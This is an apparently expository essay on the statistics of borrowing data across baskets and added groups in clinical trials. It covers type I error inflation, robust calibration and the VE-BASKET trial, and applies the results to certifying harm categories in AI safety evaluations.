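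If the drug works only in the first basket, the most powerful test uses only that basket's data. If it works equally well in both, the most powerful test pools them. No uniformly most powerful test exists, because it would have to match both of these tests, and they reject the null hypothesis on different results.

Suppose the drug's effect, where it works, is two standard errors of a single basket's mean, and both tests have a 5% error rate. When the drug works in both baskets, the pooled test has 88% power and the single-basket test has 64%. When it works only in the first, the pooled test's power falls to 41%, while the single-basket test's stays at 64%. A designer who expects the baskets to be similar can therefore gain from borrowing.

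This result is compatible with Kopp-Schneider and colleagues' result because it concerns a different kind of success. Power here means the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis that the drug fails everywhere, and the 5% ceiling applies only when that hypothesis is true. In a safety evaluation, such a rejection would mean that at least one category is safe. The evaluator wouldn't know which one, so the rejection can't justify certifying the fifth category. Sauer and colleagues advise against borrowing when trialists need to control the error rate in every basket. They also note that the example applies only approximately to yes-or-no outcomes.

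Claims to control the study-wide error rate therefore need careful reading. *Practical basket design for binary outcomes with control of family-wise error rate* (Asano, Sato and Hirakawa, 2023) combines a hierarchical model with cut-offs adjusted to the number of patients actually enrolled. This adjustment would help an evaluator whose new category has fewer prompts than planned. But the paper defines the study-wide error rate only for the case where the drug fails in every basket. This is weak control, which gives no guarantee for a model that is unsafe only in the fifth category.

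### Error rates averaged over a prior

Many Bayesians would object to judging the borrowing rule by its performance at a harm rate of exactly 10%. If the prior with σ = 0.5 is right, only about one category in 3,000 is that harmful, so false certificates are even rarer, although the rule passes nearly every unsafe category.

*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) confirms the general point for trials that borrow data on their control group. The type I error rate, averaged over the same prior that the analysis used, was exactly the intended 2.5%. The borrowing test also had more power than the ordinary one.

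The guarantee depends on the prior accurately describing the categories that evaluators meet. Suppose instead that safety training fails in one category in ten, so that those categories have a harm rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of 2%. An evaluator who keeps σ at 0.5 will certify almost all the safe categories and 79% to 90% of the unsafe ones. About 8% or 9% of the certificates will be false, although the model's estimated chance that a certified category is unsafe never exceeds 5%.

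Calderazzo and colleagues found that, in their setting, the type I error rate approaches 100% as the true control mean moves further from the outside data in the wrong direction. A popular safeguard, which mixes the informative prior with a vaguer one, helps with moderate conflicts, but in the version they tested the error rate starts rising again when the conflict is large.

Borrowing can exceed the intended error rate when events are rare, even without a conflict. In simulations for *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, the Bayesian methods came close to the intended study-wide error rate when the event probability was at least 10%. For rarer events, with 50 subjects in the current control group, every borrowing method exceeded that rate. Most harm rates of interest are below 10%.

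Calderazzo and colleagues propose capping the error rate. Their test follows the Bayesian decision as long as the equivalent significance level stays between a floor and a ceiling, for example 1% and 7.5% around a nominal 2.5%. A second version also discards the outside data once they differ too much from the new data.

Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, dispute the premise of Calderazzo and colleagues, who hold the outside data fixed and then suppose a true control mean far away from them. Friede and Röver reply that the model treats the outside data as evidence about that mean, so supposing a large gap amounts to supposing that the model is wrong. They see no reason for a Bayesian method to keep its nominal error rate in that case, since it is calibrated only on average over the prior. They argue that investigators who doubt that the two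 sources agree should build the doubt into the model, perhaps with an extra parameter for the difference between the sources. Adjusting the decision threshold seems to Friede and Röver an odd way to deal with a doubtful assumption.

For an added harm category, Calderazzo and colleagues seem to have the better starting point. The older results are already known and the new category may well differ from them, so the evaluator needs to know what happens if it does. Friede and Röver are right that a better model would help, and learning σ cut the error rate in the example from 79% to 42%. But four older categories are too few to estimate σ well. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Friede and Röver recommend testing a method under an explicit alternative to its assumptions, as the calculation with one bad category in ten does.

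A cap is also easy to apply to a single category, because the evaluator only has to choose how many harmful responses to allow. With 40 prompts, an evaluator who accepts a false certification rate of up to 10% can allow one. This gives an actual rate of 8% and raises the power for a category with a 2% harmful response rate from 45% to 81%. Allowing two raises the false certification rate to 22% and the power to 95%. The older categories can help justify a looser limit, and anyone reading the certificate can see how much the looser limit raises the false certification rate.

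### Does partial pooling make corrections unnecessary?

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue that a good hierarchical model removes the need to correct for multiple tests. Their main example is a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites. Separate tests at the 5% level found a significant effect at seven sites, which fell to five after the Bonferroni correction.

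This kind of correction leaves each estimate unchanged but widens the interval around it, which reduces statistical power. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, so a site that looks unusual by chance stands out less, and comparisons between sites produce fewer false alarms.

Gelman and colleagues also object to making type I error the thing to control. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they don't worry much about wrongly rejecting that hypothesis. They care more about getting the sign of an effect wrong or mistaking a large effect for a small one.

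Neither argument carries over well to a safety certificate:

- The null hypothesis in a safety test covers a whole range of harm rates, and some categories really are in it.
- Pooling is cautious when it pulls an estimate towards the null hypothesis. If most categories are unsafe, it will make a lucky result in one of them look less impressive and so prevent some false certificates. If most are safe, it pulls the estimate for an unsafe category towards a certificate.

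The second of these is a problem even by Gelman and colleagues' standard. In the worked example, pooling lowered the estimated harm rate from the observed 10% to 4.4%. If the true rate is 10%, pooling has made a large harm rate look small.

They acknowledge that their approach relies more on the statistical model, and they recommend adding predictors that explain differences between groups. An evaluator could include whether the developer had trained the AI model on each category. The estimate for an untrained category would then move towards the estimates for other untrained categories, if there were any.

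Later work also casts doubt on whether pooling automatically corrects for multiple tests. Standard exchangeable priors let too many false predictors into a statistical model, so *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework* (2026) builds the correction explicitly into the prior. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of methods for online experiments, finds that a prior estimated from past experiments reduces but does not eliminate the inflation of false positives across several metrics. That approach also treats all the metrics as exchangeable.

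Pooling can produce more positive verdicts even when analysts add it as a precaution. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on language-model evaluation, tested whether an effect was small enough to ignore in each of nine comparisons. When the comparisons were analyzed separately, the verdict was yes for six and undecided for three. With a hierarchical model, which the paper introduces because running many tests risks misleading verdicts, it was yes for all nine. The three extra verdicts may well be correct, but they came from sharing data across the comparisons rather than from new data.

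### Adding arms to platform trials

Platform trials test several treatments against a shared control group and can add new treatments, called arms, while they run. Statisticians have worked out in detail how an extra test in these trials affects the study-wide error rate.

Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues (2020), in *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*, derived a formula for two arms that share some of their control patients. With equal numbers allocated to each arm, the correlation between the two test statistics is

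ρ = A / (A + 1) × (shared control patients / all control patients in one comparison),

where *A* is the number of patients in a treatment arm for each control patient. A higher correlation lowers the chance of at least one error, because the errors tend to occur together. The effect is small. With two tests at 2.5% each and *A* equal to 1, the study-wide rate is 4.5% if both arms start together and close to 5% if they hardly overlap. The number of arms matters far more than when they join.

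Adding a category late therefore has no special disadvantage for an evaluator who analyses each category separately. This doesn't carry over to borrowing, because the formula assumes that each test keeps its own error rate. Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials*, also point out that if an unlucky shared control group leads to one false positive, it will probably lead to others. Similarly, an unusually clean set of older categories could lead to false certifications in every category that borrows from them.

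Correcting for an added group is easier when the addition is planned. The designers of RAMPART, a kidney cancer trial, expected to add a third arm and had to keep the study-wide error rate at 2.5%. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues report that each comparison could use a significance level of 0.0097 if the arm joined, and that the two original comparisons could use 0.015 if it didn't. When an added arm is unplanned, investigators have to use stricter significance levels for the comparisons already under way, which then need more patients.

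Researchers disagree about whether such tests need a joint correction. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues would correct for several doses of one drug, but generally not for unrelated drugs that happen to share a trial. Harm categories fall between these cases, because the same model is tested for different failures.

Lee and colleagues also warn that comparing a new arm with all past control patients can be biased, because patients or standard care may change during a long trial. It is safer to use only the controls recruited alongside the new arm. Similarly, in a safety evaluation, the developer may have updated the model since the first categories were tested, or the evaluator may have changed the automatic judge. The evaluator can rerun some of the older prompts with the new ones, which is much easier than recruiting new control patients.

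### Error budgets for tests that arrive over time

An evaluator who doesn't know how many categories will be added can't divide the permitted error rate by their number. Online error control instead sets the significance level for each test as it arrives, using only the results so far. *Online error rate control for platform trials* (Robertson, Wason and colleagues, 2023) compared several such methods. Without any correction, testing 20 ineffective treatments at 2.5% each gave a study-wide error rate of up to 40%.

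The simplest version is a fixed budget. Suppose an evaluator allows a 5% chance of false certification for the whole study and assigns 1% to each of the first four categories, leaving 1% for the fifth. With a tolerance of 10%, certifying the fifth category at the 1% level would take 44 prompts, all answered safely, compared with 29 at the 5% level. If the evaluator has already used the whole 5%, they cannot certify the fifth category within the budget, however many prompts they run.

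Other methods let the budget grow with each discovery. They control the false discovery rate, which for a safety evaluation would be the expected share of certificates that are false. One of them, LOND, loosens the significance level as the number of discoveries rises. Robertson and colleagues consider LOND a good compromise for trials that test arms one at a time. When they applied the methods to seven arms of the prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE at a level of 2.5%, uncorrected testing found three effective treatments, LOND found one, and LORD, another of these methods, found none.

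Loosening the test after each success seems risky for safety certificates. An evaluator who has certified four categories would apply a more lenient test to the fifth, when a single bad category is easiest to miss. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations, the methods that control the false discovery rate had a study-wide error rate above 2.5% when several effective treatments came first and the trial had more than five arms. ADDIS-spending, which controls the study-wide error rate directly, did not exceed 2.5% under those conditions.

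These methods can't correct a verdict that relies on borrowing, because they assume that each test's *p*-value is valid on its own. This means that an unsafe category gets a *p*-value below 5% no more than 5% of the time. The posterior probability from a hierarchical model doesn't have this guarantee, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't produce a valid *p*-value. An evaluator could apply the error budget to separate tests and report the borrowed estimates next to them.

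### Choosing a category after seeing the results

All of this assumes that the decision to add a category doesn't depend on the results. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that past results influence which treatments a real trial tests next, and that their simulations leave this out. Three problems can arise when the decision does depend on the results.

The simplest error is using the same data to choose a category and to certify it. Suppose an evaluator tries 40 prompts in each of ten candidate categories, all with a harm rate of 10%, and adds any category that produced no harmful responses. Each category has only a 1.5% chance of qualifying, but the chance that at least one does is 14%. Testing the chosen category on 40 new prompts brings the chance of falsely certifying it back to 1.5%.

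Trial statisticians also have methods that reuse the earlier data safely. A combination test merges the evidence from before and after the change by a rule fixed in advance. The conditional error approach limits the error probability in the redesigned part of the study to what remained under the original design. According to *Flexible selection of a single treatment incorporating short‐term endpoint information*, both methods let investigators choose treatments at an interim analysis and still control the study-wide error rate. Investigators can also base the choice on data from outside the trial without raising that rate. Lee and colleagues warn that the conditional error approach can become very conservative when investigators add many arms.

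The second problem is specific to borrowing, and fresh prompts don't solve it. Evaluators may add a category because users have reported harmful answers in it. They then have reason to expect a higher harm rate there before testing starts, so the category is not exchangeable with the others. Testing that category alone on new prompts remains valid, but a hierarchical model would still pull its estimated harm rate towards those of the older categories.

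The third problem is that new categories can change the verdict on an old one. With the half-normal prior of scale 1 and four older categories, the category with four harmful responses in 40 has a 0.89 probability of being below the tolerance, so it fails. Adding four more categories with the same good results raises the probability to 0.98, so the category passes even though the model was given no new prompts in it. This is reasonable if the extra categories are a fair sample of what the model might do. If the developer picked them because the model handles them well, they shouldn't count, and an evaluator can keep them from counting by deciding in advance which categories may borrow evidence from which.

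## Simulated trials that add a group midway

Most simulations of borrowing keep the same groups throughout. They come first here because any errors that borrowing causes among the old groups carry over to a new one. "Error rate" here means the rate for a single basket, which in a safety evaluation would be the rate of false certification.

### Error rates when the groups are fixed

Researchers usually calibrate the cut-off to a 10% error rate under the global null and then use it in every other scenario. Daniells and colleagues collected the highest error rates this produced in mixed scenarios for EXNEX, the model that lets each group either borrow from the others or be analysed on its own. The rates were 17.3% in their own 2023 comparison of borrowing models, 23.5% in a study by Chen and Hsiao, and 33.6% in one by Jin and colleagues.

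The 17.3% comes from trials with five baskets of 13 patients, in which a response rate of 15% counted as ineffective. The drug worked well in two baskets (45%), moderately in two (35%) and not at all in the fifth. When the drug worked at 45% in all four other baskets, the error rate in the fifth was slightly lower, at 16.1%, probably because a basket at 35% looks more like an ineffective one, so the model borrows more from it.

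In a doctoral thesis, Daniells repeated the comparison with ten baskets. The table shows the error rate when the drug is ineffective in exactly one basket and has a 45% response rate in all the others.

| Model | Five baskets | Ten baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | about 10% | 10.2% |
| Modified EXNEX, strictest setting | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| EXNEX | 16.1% | 30.5% |
| Hierarchical model | 42.1% | 76.8% |

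Daniells and colleagues developed the modified EXNEX. At its strictest setting, a basket can borrow only if at least one other basket has exactly the same observed response rate. Even so, the method's error rate was about two thirds higher with ten baskets than with five.

These percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of patients. A basket with a true response rate of 15% produces four or more responders among 13 patients 12% of the time, three or more 31% of the time, and two or more 60% of the time. A separate analysis calibrated to 10% therefore needs about four responders. With nine effective baskets to borrow from, EXNEX behaves like a rule that needs only three. Its error rate stays between 29% and 31% with six to nine of the ten baskets effective. The hierarchical model has no independent part to limit the borrowing, and its error rate climbs from 42% with six effective baskets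 to 77% with nine. Because 77% is higher than the 60% chance of two or more responders, a single responder must sometimes be enough.

Daniells recalibrated the cut-offs for ten baskets, so the increase isn't due to using cut-offs meant for a smaller trial. As a safety evaluation gains safe categories, it becomes more likely to certify an unsafe one, and calibrating under the global null doesn't prevent this.

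Averaging over many possible trials can hide the problem. Daniells and colleagues also simulated 20,000 trials in which they drew each basket's true response rate at random, either from 0 to 15% or from 35% to 50%. EXNEX's average error rate was only 3.2%, and every method stayed below 10%. But most ineffective baskets had rates well below 15%, where false positives are rare, and only about one trial in six had exactly one ineffective basket.

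### Tuning a design for different goals

A designer can change the borrowing as well as the cut-off. Sauer and colleagues tested how much the outcome depends on the designer's goal. They used the Fujikawa design, which adds a fraction of each group's data to the others, and tuned its cut-off and two borrowing settings for twelve different goals. They did this for seven sets of simulated trials, with 3 to 20 baskets and 15 to 54 patients in each basket.

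For a trial with three baskets of 24 patients, the best settings for borrowing depended on the tuning goal and the scenarios used. When Sauer and colleagues tuned the settings in a single scenario to maximise the chance of detecting at least one disease in which the drug works, the trial borrowed between baskets with quite different results, which they rated too liberal. Tuning for the same goal on average over several scenarios led to borrowing only between very similar baskets, which they rated conservative. When they subtracted the study-wide error rate from the power and averaged over the scenarios, the best setting was no borrowing.

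Another goal was to maximise the expected number of correct verdicts. The averaged version of this goal was also too liberal until Sauer and colleagues heavily penalised settings that let any basket's error rate reach 20%. The penalty raised the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.999 and brought the rating down to moderate. "Moderate" is a generous term, since it allows a study-wide error rate of up to twice the nominal level and an error rate of up to 20% in a single basket. In a safety evaluation, the single-basket rate would mean up to a one in five chance of certifying an unsafe category, which few people would accept.

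Fujikawa and colleagues' default settings did not solve the problem either. The looser defaults were too liberal in six of the seven sets of trials. The stricter defaults were moderate in two sets, liberal in three and too liberal in two.

For the largest trials, with nine baskets of 23 patients or 20 baskets of 24, all twelve goals led to no borrowing. Both sets of defaults were too liberal for the nine-basket trials. Sauer and colleagues explain that the design doesn't limit total borrowing, so data from many other baskets can overwhelm a basket's own results. These trials are the closest of the seven to safety testing, because their response rates were 1% and 10%.

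The tuned designs also depended on the choice of scenarios. In one set of four-basket trials, Sauer and colleagues included two extra scenarios in which the drug worked in most or all of the baskets. The tuned designs for that set were slightly more liberal, presumably because power counts for more when more baskets are effective. Readers therefore need to know the goal and scenarios used to tune a borrowing design to judge a claim that it is optimal. Sauer and colleagues cite a review in which many trials did not report how the investigators had chosen their borrowing settings.

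### Four ways to handle a new basket

Daniells and colleagues published the final version of their study of added baskets in March 2025. They simulated trials with four existing baskets of 24 patients each and one new basket of 14 patients that joined midway. They counted a response rate of 0.2 as ineffective and 0.4 as effective. The sample sizes came from a standard trial design with a 10% error rate and 80% power. They ran 10,000 simulated trials per scenario and analyzed each trial once, after all its results were in.

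Investigators who add a basket have to decide which baskets may borrow from which, and whether to recalibrate the cut-offs. Daniells and colleagues compared four approaches, all of which use EXNEX for the existing baskets:

- **Independent.** The existing baskets borrow from each other. The investigators analyse the new basket alone and calibrate a separate cut-off for it.
- **Unplanned.** All five baskets borrow from each other, but the cut-offs come from simulations of only the four existing baskets. The new basket gets the cut-off of the existing basket closest to it in size.
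- **Planned, one model.** All five baskets borrow from each other, and the investigators calibrate the cut-offs for all five before the trial.
- **Planned, two models.** One model contains only the existing baskets and provides their verdicts. A second model contains all five baskets, but the investigators use it only for the new basket's verdict.

With two statistical models, the new basket can borrow from the existing ones, but they can't borrow from it. In a safety evaluation, this would stop a developer from making a failed category pass by adding new categories that the AI model handles well.

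### The robust calibration procedure

Daniells and colleagues calibrated each approach twice, once under the global null and once with a method of their own, the robust calibration procedure, which uses several scenarios at once. The procedure works as follows:

1. The statistician lists the scenarios to guard against. For the new basket there were five. The drug fails in the new basket in all of them, and the number of existing baskets in which it works runs from zero to four.
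2. Each scenario gets a whole-number weight that reflects its importance or likelihood. Daniells and colleagues gave them all a weight of 1 in the main study.
3. The statistician simulates many trials in each scenario, fits the borrowing model to each trial, and records the posterior probability that the drug works in each basket.
4. Only the probabilities for truly ineffective baskets count, because only those baskets can produce a false positive. A scenario with a weight of 2 contributes two copies of each probability.
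5. The statistician combines the probabilities from all the scenarios and sets the cut-off at the value that 10% of them exceed. Baskets of the same size share a cut-off.

The unplanned approach can't include a basket that nobody expected, so its calibration used four scenarios for the existing baskets alone. The two methods gave these cut-offs:

| Approach | Global null: existing baskets | Global null: new basket | Robust: existing baskets | Robust: new basket |
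|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.890 |
| Unplanned | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Planned, one model | 0.857 | 0.841 | 0.903 | 0.902 |
| Planned, two models | 0.860 | 0.841 | 0.903 | 0.902 |

The new basket's cut-off under independent analysis should be the same with either method, because the other baskets do not affect it. An earlier version of the study by Daniells and colleagues gives 0.900 and 0.899, so the 0.890 may be a misprint.

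The 0.841 helps explain why calibrating under the global null goes wrong. In that scenario, the new basket borrows from four ineffective baskets, which lowers its posterior probability. High probabilities are then rare, so a low cut-off is enough to keep the error rate at 10%. If the drug works in the existing baskets, borrowing raises the new basket's probability instead, but the new basket still has to clear only the same low cut-off.

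Robust calibration makes the cut-off stricter, but it controls the error rate only on average over the listed scenarios. With 10,000 simulated trials in each of five scenarios, the new basket would have 50,000 recorded probabilities, and 5,000 of them would exceed the cut-off. Most of these 5,000 false positives come from the scenarios in which the drug works in several existing baskets.

### What happened to the new basket

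The supplement to the earlier version gives the new basket's results in each scenario. The table shows the results for the planned approach with two models and robust calibration, except that the power in the second row comes from the unplanned approach. The two approaches gave nearly the same results in the other rows.

| Existing baskets where the drug works | Error rate if it fails in the new basket | Power if it works in the new basket |
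|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 53.8% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 67.7% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 72.5% |

With independent analysis, the error rate was about 10% and the power about 65% in every row.

The five error rates average 10%, as intended. But the rate is 13% in the last row, which describes an evaluator who adds a category after finding the other four safe. The first row has the lowest error rate, but it applies to a model that is unsafe in every older category, and an evaluator would be unlikely to want to borrow a good verdict from those.

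Calibrating under the global null was much worse in the case that matters most here. When the new basket was the only ineffective one, Daniells and colleagues found an error rate of nearly 30%, almost three times the target. Robust calibration cut this to about 13%, but it also reduced the new basket's power:

| Scenario | Independent | Borrowing, global-null calibration | Borrowing, robust calibration |
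|---|---|---|---|
| Drug fails only in the new basket: error rate | 10% | up to 29% | 13% |
| Drug works only in the new basket: power | 65% | at least 61% | 54% |
| Drug works in all baskets: power | 65% | up to 86% | 72% |

Borrowing can reduce power as well as raise it. If the drug works only in the new basket, the four ineffective baskets pull its estimate down, and power falls from 65% to 53.8%. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent error would be failing to certify the one safe category of an otherwise unsafe model. That would disadvantage the developer, but it is much less worrying than certifying the one unsafe category of an otherwise safe model.

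Counting responders again shows what borrowing did. Suppose a separate test of the new basket declares the drug effective if at least a certain number of its 14 patients respond. The binomial distribution gives the following error rates and power:

| Responders needed | Error rate at a response rate of 0.2 | Power at a response rate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 88% |
| 5 | 13% | 72% |
| 6 | 4% | 51% |

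With robust calibration, the borrowing model performs almost exactly like a separate test that requires five responders when the four existing baskets are effective, and much like one that requires six when they are ineffective. Calibrating under the global null lowers the requirement to about four when the existing baskets are effective. Borrowing changed the requirement by only one or two responders in all these simulations, but in a basket of 14 patients that is enough to triple the error rate.

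The increase in power from 65% to 72.5% therefore comes with a higher error rate. A separate test that needs five responders has the same power and the same 13% error rate, as the proof by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues suggests it should. But borrowing also lowers the number of responders required when the drug works in other baskets and raises it when the drug doesn't. This is useful if the other baskets are a good guide to the new one, but otherwise the requirement moves in the wrong direction.

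The independent analysis controls errors best, with an error rate of 10% in the simulations, but no fixed number of responders out of 14 gives exactly that rate. The simulations probably reached it because the cut-off coincides with the posterior probability for five responders. The software estimates that probability by random sampling, so some trials with five responders pass and others fail. Investigators who wanted a firm ceiling of 10% would have to require six responders, which reduces the power to 51% in a basket this small.

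A statistician could choose the weights to protect the new basket better. Daniells and colleagues report that putting more weight on scenarios with many effective baskets makes the cut-offs stricter, which lowers both the error rate and the power. At the extreme, the statistician could calibrate only for the scenario in which the new basket is the sole ineffective one. The error rate in that scenario would then be 10%, but when all four existing baskets are effective, the new basket's power could not be much above the 65% of an independent analysis, so borrowing would no longer be worthwhile.

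Neither approach was better in every scenario when the trial was judged as a whole. When the drug failed in every basket, the study-wide error rate with robust calibration was 29% for the independent approach and 23% for the planned approach with one model. When the drug worked in every basket, all five verdicts were correct in 40% of trials with the independent approach and 48% with the one-model approach. When it failed only in the new basket, the independent approach did better, at 54% against 50%.

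### What happened to the existing baskets

Letting the existing baskets borrow from the new one had only a small effect on them. When the drug worked in one existing basket and nowhere else, the power in that basket was 75.7% without borrowing from the new basket and 74.1% with borrowing under the planned approach with one model. The unplanned approach gave 73.7%, two percentage points lower than without borrowing, which was the largest difference in the six main scenarios. When the drug also worked in the new basket, borrowing raised the existing basket's power to 77.7%.

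Errors in the existing baskets look well controlled in the main results, where the published paper reports rates at or below 10% in all six scenarios with robust calibration. However, none of those scenarios has one existing basket that is ineffective while most of the others are effective, which is when borrowing does the most damage.

In one such case from the supplement, the drug works in the new basket and in three of the four existing ones. With robust calibration, Daniells and colleagues found an error rate of 14.2% in the ineffective basket when its analysis borrowed only from the other existing baskets, and 16.7% when it also borrowed from the new one. Under the global null calibration, the highest error rate in an existing basket was almost 19%.

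If the new basket was also ineffective, borrowing from it barely changed the error rate, from 14.2% to 13.9%. Adding a safe category can therefore make it easier to certify an unsafe older one, and adding an unsafe category can make it slightly harder to certify the safe ones. The effect is small with one new category, and using two models avoids it. But the older categories still borrow from one another, so the errors they cause in each other remain.

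### Why size and date of entry mattered less than differences in response

A basket that joins late has less time to recruit, so Daniells and colleagues used the number of patients in the new basket to represent when it joined. They varied this number from 1 to 24, and also varied the size of the existing baskets. Where the approach allowed it, they recalibrated the cut-offs for each size.

The number of patients in the new basket barely affected the error rates and power of the existing baskets. These varied far more between scenarios with different numbers of effective baskets. Daniells and colleagues conclude that errors in the existing baskets come mainly from differences in response rates between the new and existing baskets.

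The model's structure makes this plausible. The new basket can influence an existing one only through the shared mean and spread, which all five baskets help determine. The existing basket also has 24 patients, and EXNEX gives it a 50% prior probability of being estimated without borrowing. If the new basket's response rate is similar to the others, borrowing from it does little harm, however many patients it has. If its rate is very different, adding patients makes the difference clearer, which pulls the shared mean further but also increases the estimated spread and so reduces borrowing.

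The new basket's size affected its own results more than those of the other baskets. Its power generally rose with the number of patients. When the drug worked in every basket, the new basket's power under the planned approaches first reached the 80% target at 18 patients. Its error rate rose and fell as the number of patients increased, with no overall trend, because the number of responders needed can change only by whole numbers.

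The highest error rate was 23.8%, for a new basket of two patients when the drug worked in all the existing baskets. In an ineffective basket, both patients respond only 4% of the time, so one responder must often have been enough to declare the drug effective. The error rate was this high even though the statisticians had calibrated the cut-off for a basket of two, which is a reason not to issue any verdict on a tiny group. Borrowing makes less difference as the new basket grows, and Daniells and colleagues suggest that with a large enough sample it may be best always to analyse the new basket independently.

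The true response rates stay the same throughout each simulated trial, so a late start only reduces the number of patients. The simulations therefore don't show that the date of entry is harmless in general. They leave out the changes over time that Lee and colleagues warn about, which can make older results a poor guide to a new group of any size.

### Random response rates and two new baskets

A response rate of exactly 0.2 is the hardest ineffective case because it lies on the boundary, so Daniells and colleagues also ran simulations that drew the new basket's rate at random from a range. When the range was 0.1 to 0.2 and the drug worked in all the existing baskets, the new basket's error rate was 5.1% with independent analysis and 5.5% with borrowing. The independent and unplanned approaches led to different conclusions about the new basket in only 40 of 10,000 trials, and the independent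 approach was correct in all 40. At least with EXNEX and robust calibration, borrowing mainly causes errors for groups that only just fail the standard.

They also compared the four approaches in pairs, counting which one was right more often when the two disagreed about any basket. The independent approach won 22 of its 36 comparisons. Most of these wins came when the response rates differed between baskets, while the borrowing approaches did better when the rates were similar. The number of wins depends on how many settings of each kind the researchers included, so an investigator can't use it to choose an approach. A more useful result is that planning for the new basket beat adding it unplanned in almost all settings, except when the drug failed in all the existing baskets.

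Not planning for new baskets did more harm in a smaller trial. In another set of simulations, Daniells and colleagues started with two baskets of 24 patients and added two of 14. The unplanned approach could therefore be calibrated on only two baskets and two scenarios. Its cut-off was 0.865, compared with 0.900 for the planned approach with one model, and its error rate reached 18.3%. With four existing baskets, the unplanned cut-off had been slightly stricter than the planned one, so an unplanned addition can leave the cut-off too strict or too lenient.

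When several baskets join at the same time, they can also borrow only from each other, not from the existing baskets. The same trade-off appears on a smaller scale. If the drug worked in both new baskets, borrowing raised their power from 66.2% to 70.6%. If it worked in only one, the power in that basket fell to 60.1% and the error rate in the other rose to about 12%. An evaluator who adds two categories for different reasons, such as a new law and a series of user complaints, would have little cause to expect them to behave alike.

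### Limits of the simulations

The main study adds a single basket to four of equal size, at a time the investigators know in advance. Evaluations, by contrast, may have a thousand prompts in one category and 40 in another. Daniells and colleagues expect smaller existing baskets to gain more power from borrowing but also to suffer more false positives, as smaller baskets did in their 2023 comparison. They didn't test this for added baskets. The new basket was also never larger than the existing ones, so the simulations don't cover the case where an evaluator adds a large category to several small ones.

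If the date when a new basket will be added is unknown, its final size is also unknown. Daniells and colleagues suggest simulating a range of sizes and calibrating the cut-off for the size with the highest error rate. This protects against errors at every size in the range, but the cut-off may be so strict that the trial has little power.

All four approaches use EXNEX with the same priors. In the earlier version of the study, Daniells and colleagues say they expect even higher error rates from models that borrow between all the baskets whenever response rates differ. Their results for fixed groups support this, since the hierarchical model's error rate was more than twice that of EXNEX. They calibrated only the cut-offs and left the choice of priors to further research.

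The simulated trials also have no interim analyses, so no basket can close early for poor results, and the new basket joins every trial regardless of the existing baskets' results. If investigators added a group because early results looked promising, they would be borrowing from baskets partly selected for their success, and none of the study's error rates account for that selection.

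## What real basket trials did with added groups

Daniells and colleagues cite two cancer trials in which investigators can form a new basket midway from patients already enrolled. The investigators in both appear to analyse every basket separately, so neither trial tested borrowing. Statisticians have since reanalysed the published results of one, VE-BASKET, with borrowing models.

### How VE-BASKET changed as it ran

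Vemurafenib blocks the overactive protein produced by a BRAF gene with a V600 mutation. About half of melanoma patients with the mutation respond to it. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of the drug in other cancers with the same mutation. The trial enrolled 122 patients at 23 centres between April 2012 and June 2014. It opened with six disease baskets (lung, colorectal, bile duct, breast and ovarian cancer, and multiple myeloma) and an "all others" basket.

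The three baskets that enrolled too few patients were ovarian cancer, myeloma and breast cancer, which closed with a single patient. Hyman and colleagues moved all these patients into the "all others" basket.

The protocol also let the investigators analyse a disease as its own basket if enough patients with it enrolled under "all others". They did this twice, once for anaplastic thyroid cancer and once for two closely related rare diseases, Erdheim–Chester disease and Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis, which formed the histiocytosis basket.

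The investigators formed these baskets based on the number of patients, not their responses, so they avoided selecting groups by their results. The histiocytosis basket may still not have been exchangeable with the others, since other doctors reported dramatic responses to vemurafenib in these diseases in 2013, while the trial was enrolling.

Hyman and colleagues added one more group for the opposite reason. Vemurafenib was failing in colorectal cancer, and laboratory work suggested that the tumours resisted it through a second protein, EGFR. They amended the protocol and gave a new group of colorectal patients vemurafenib with cetuximab, which blocks EGFR. An AI evaluator does something similar when testing a model that a developer has patched after it failed a category.

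The table gives the preliminary results. The last column is the posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 15%, the rate that counted as inactive. This probability comes from analysing each basket alone with a flat prior.

| Basket | When it joined | Responders | Response rate | Probability above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histiocytosis | Midway | 6 of 14 | 43% | 0.996 |
| Lung | Start | 8 of 19 | 42% | 0.999 |
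| Thyroid | Midway | 2 of 7 | 29% | 0.89 |
| Bile duct | Start | 1 of 8 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Colorectal, with cetuximab | Midway | 1 of 26 | 4% | 0.07 |
| Colorectal, vemurafenib alone | Start | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.17 |

One of the two strongest results therefore came from a basket added after the trial opened. Hyman and colleagues concluded that the mutation is a useful target in some types of cancer but not others.

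Their own analysis did not borrow across baskets. They used a separate two-stage design for each basket, which required 7, 13 or 19 patients depending on the results, and they did not correct for testing several baskets. They described their findings as signals to follow up in later studies, which is a much weaker claim than a certificate.

### What borrowing would have done to the results

Pooling all the data is the simplest form of borrowing, and the result depends on which groups are included. Among patients who took vemurafenib alone in the five disease baskets, 17 of 58 (29%) responded. If the true rate were 15%, a result at least this good would occur 0.4% of the time, so a pooled analysis would lead to the conclusion that the drug is effective in all five baskets, including colorectal cancer, where nobody responded.

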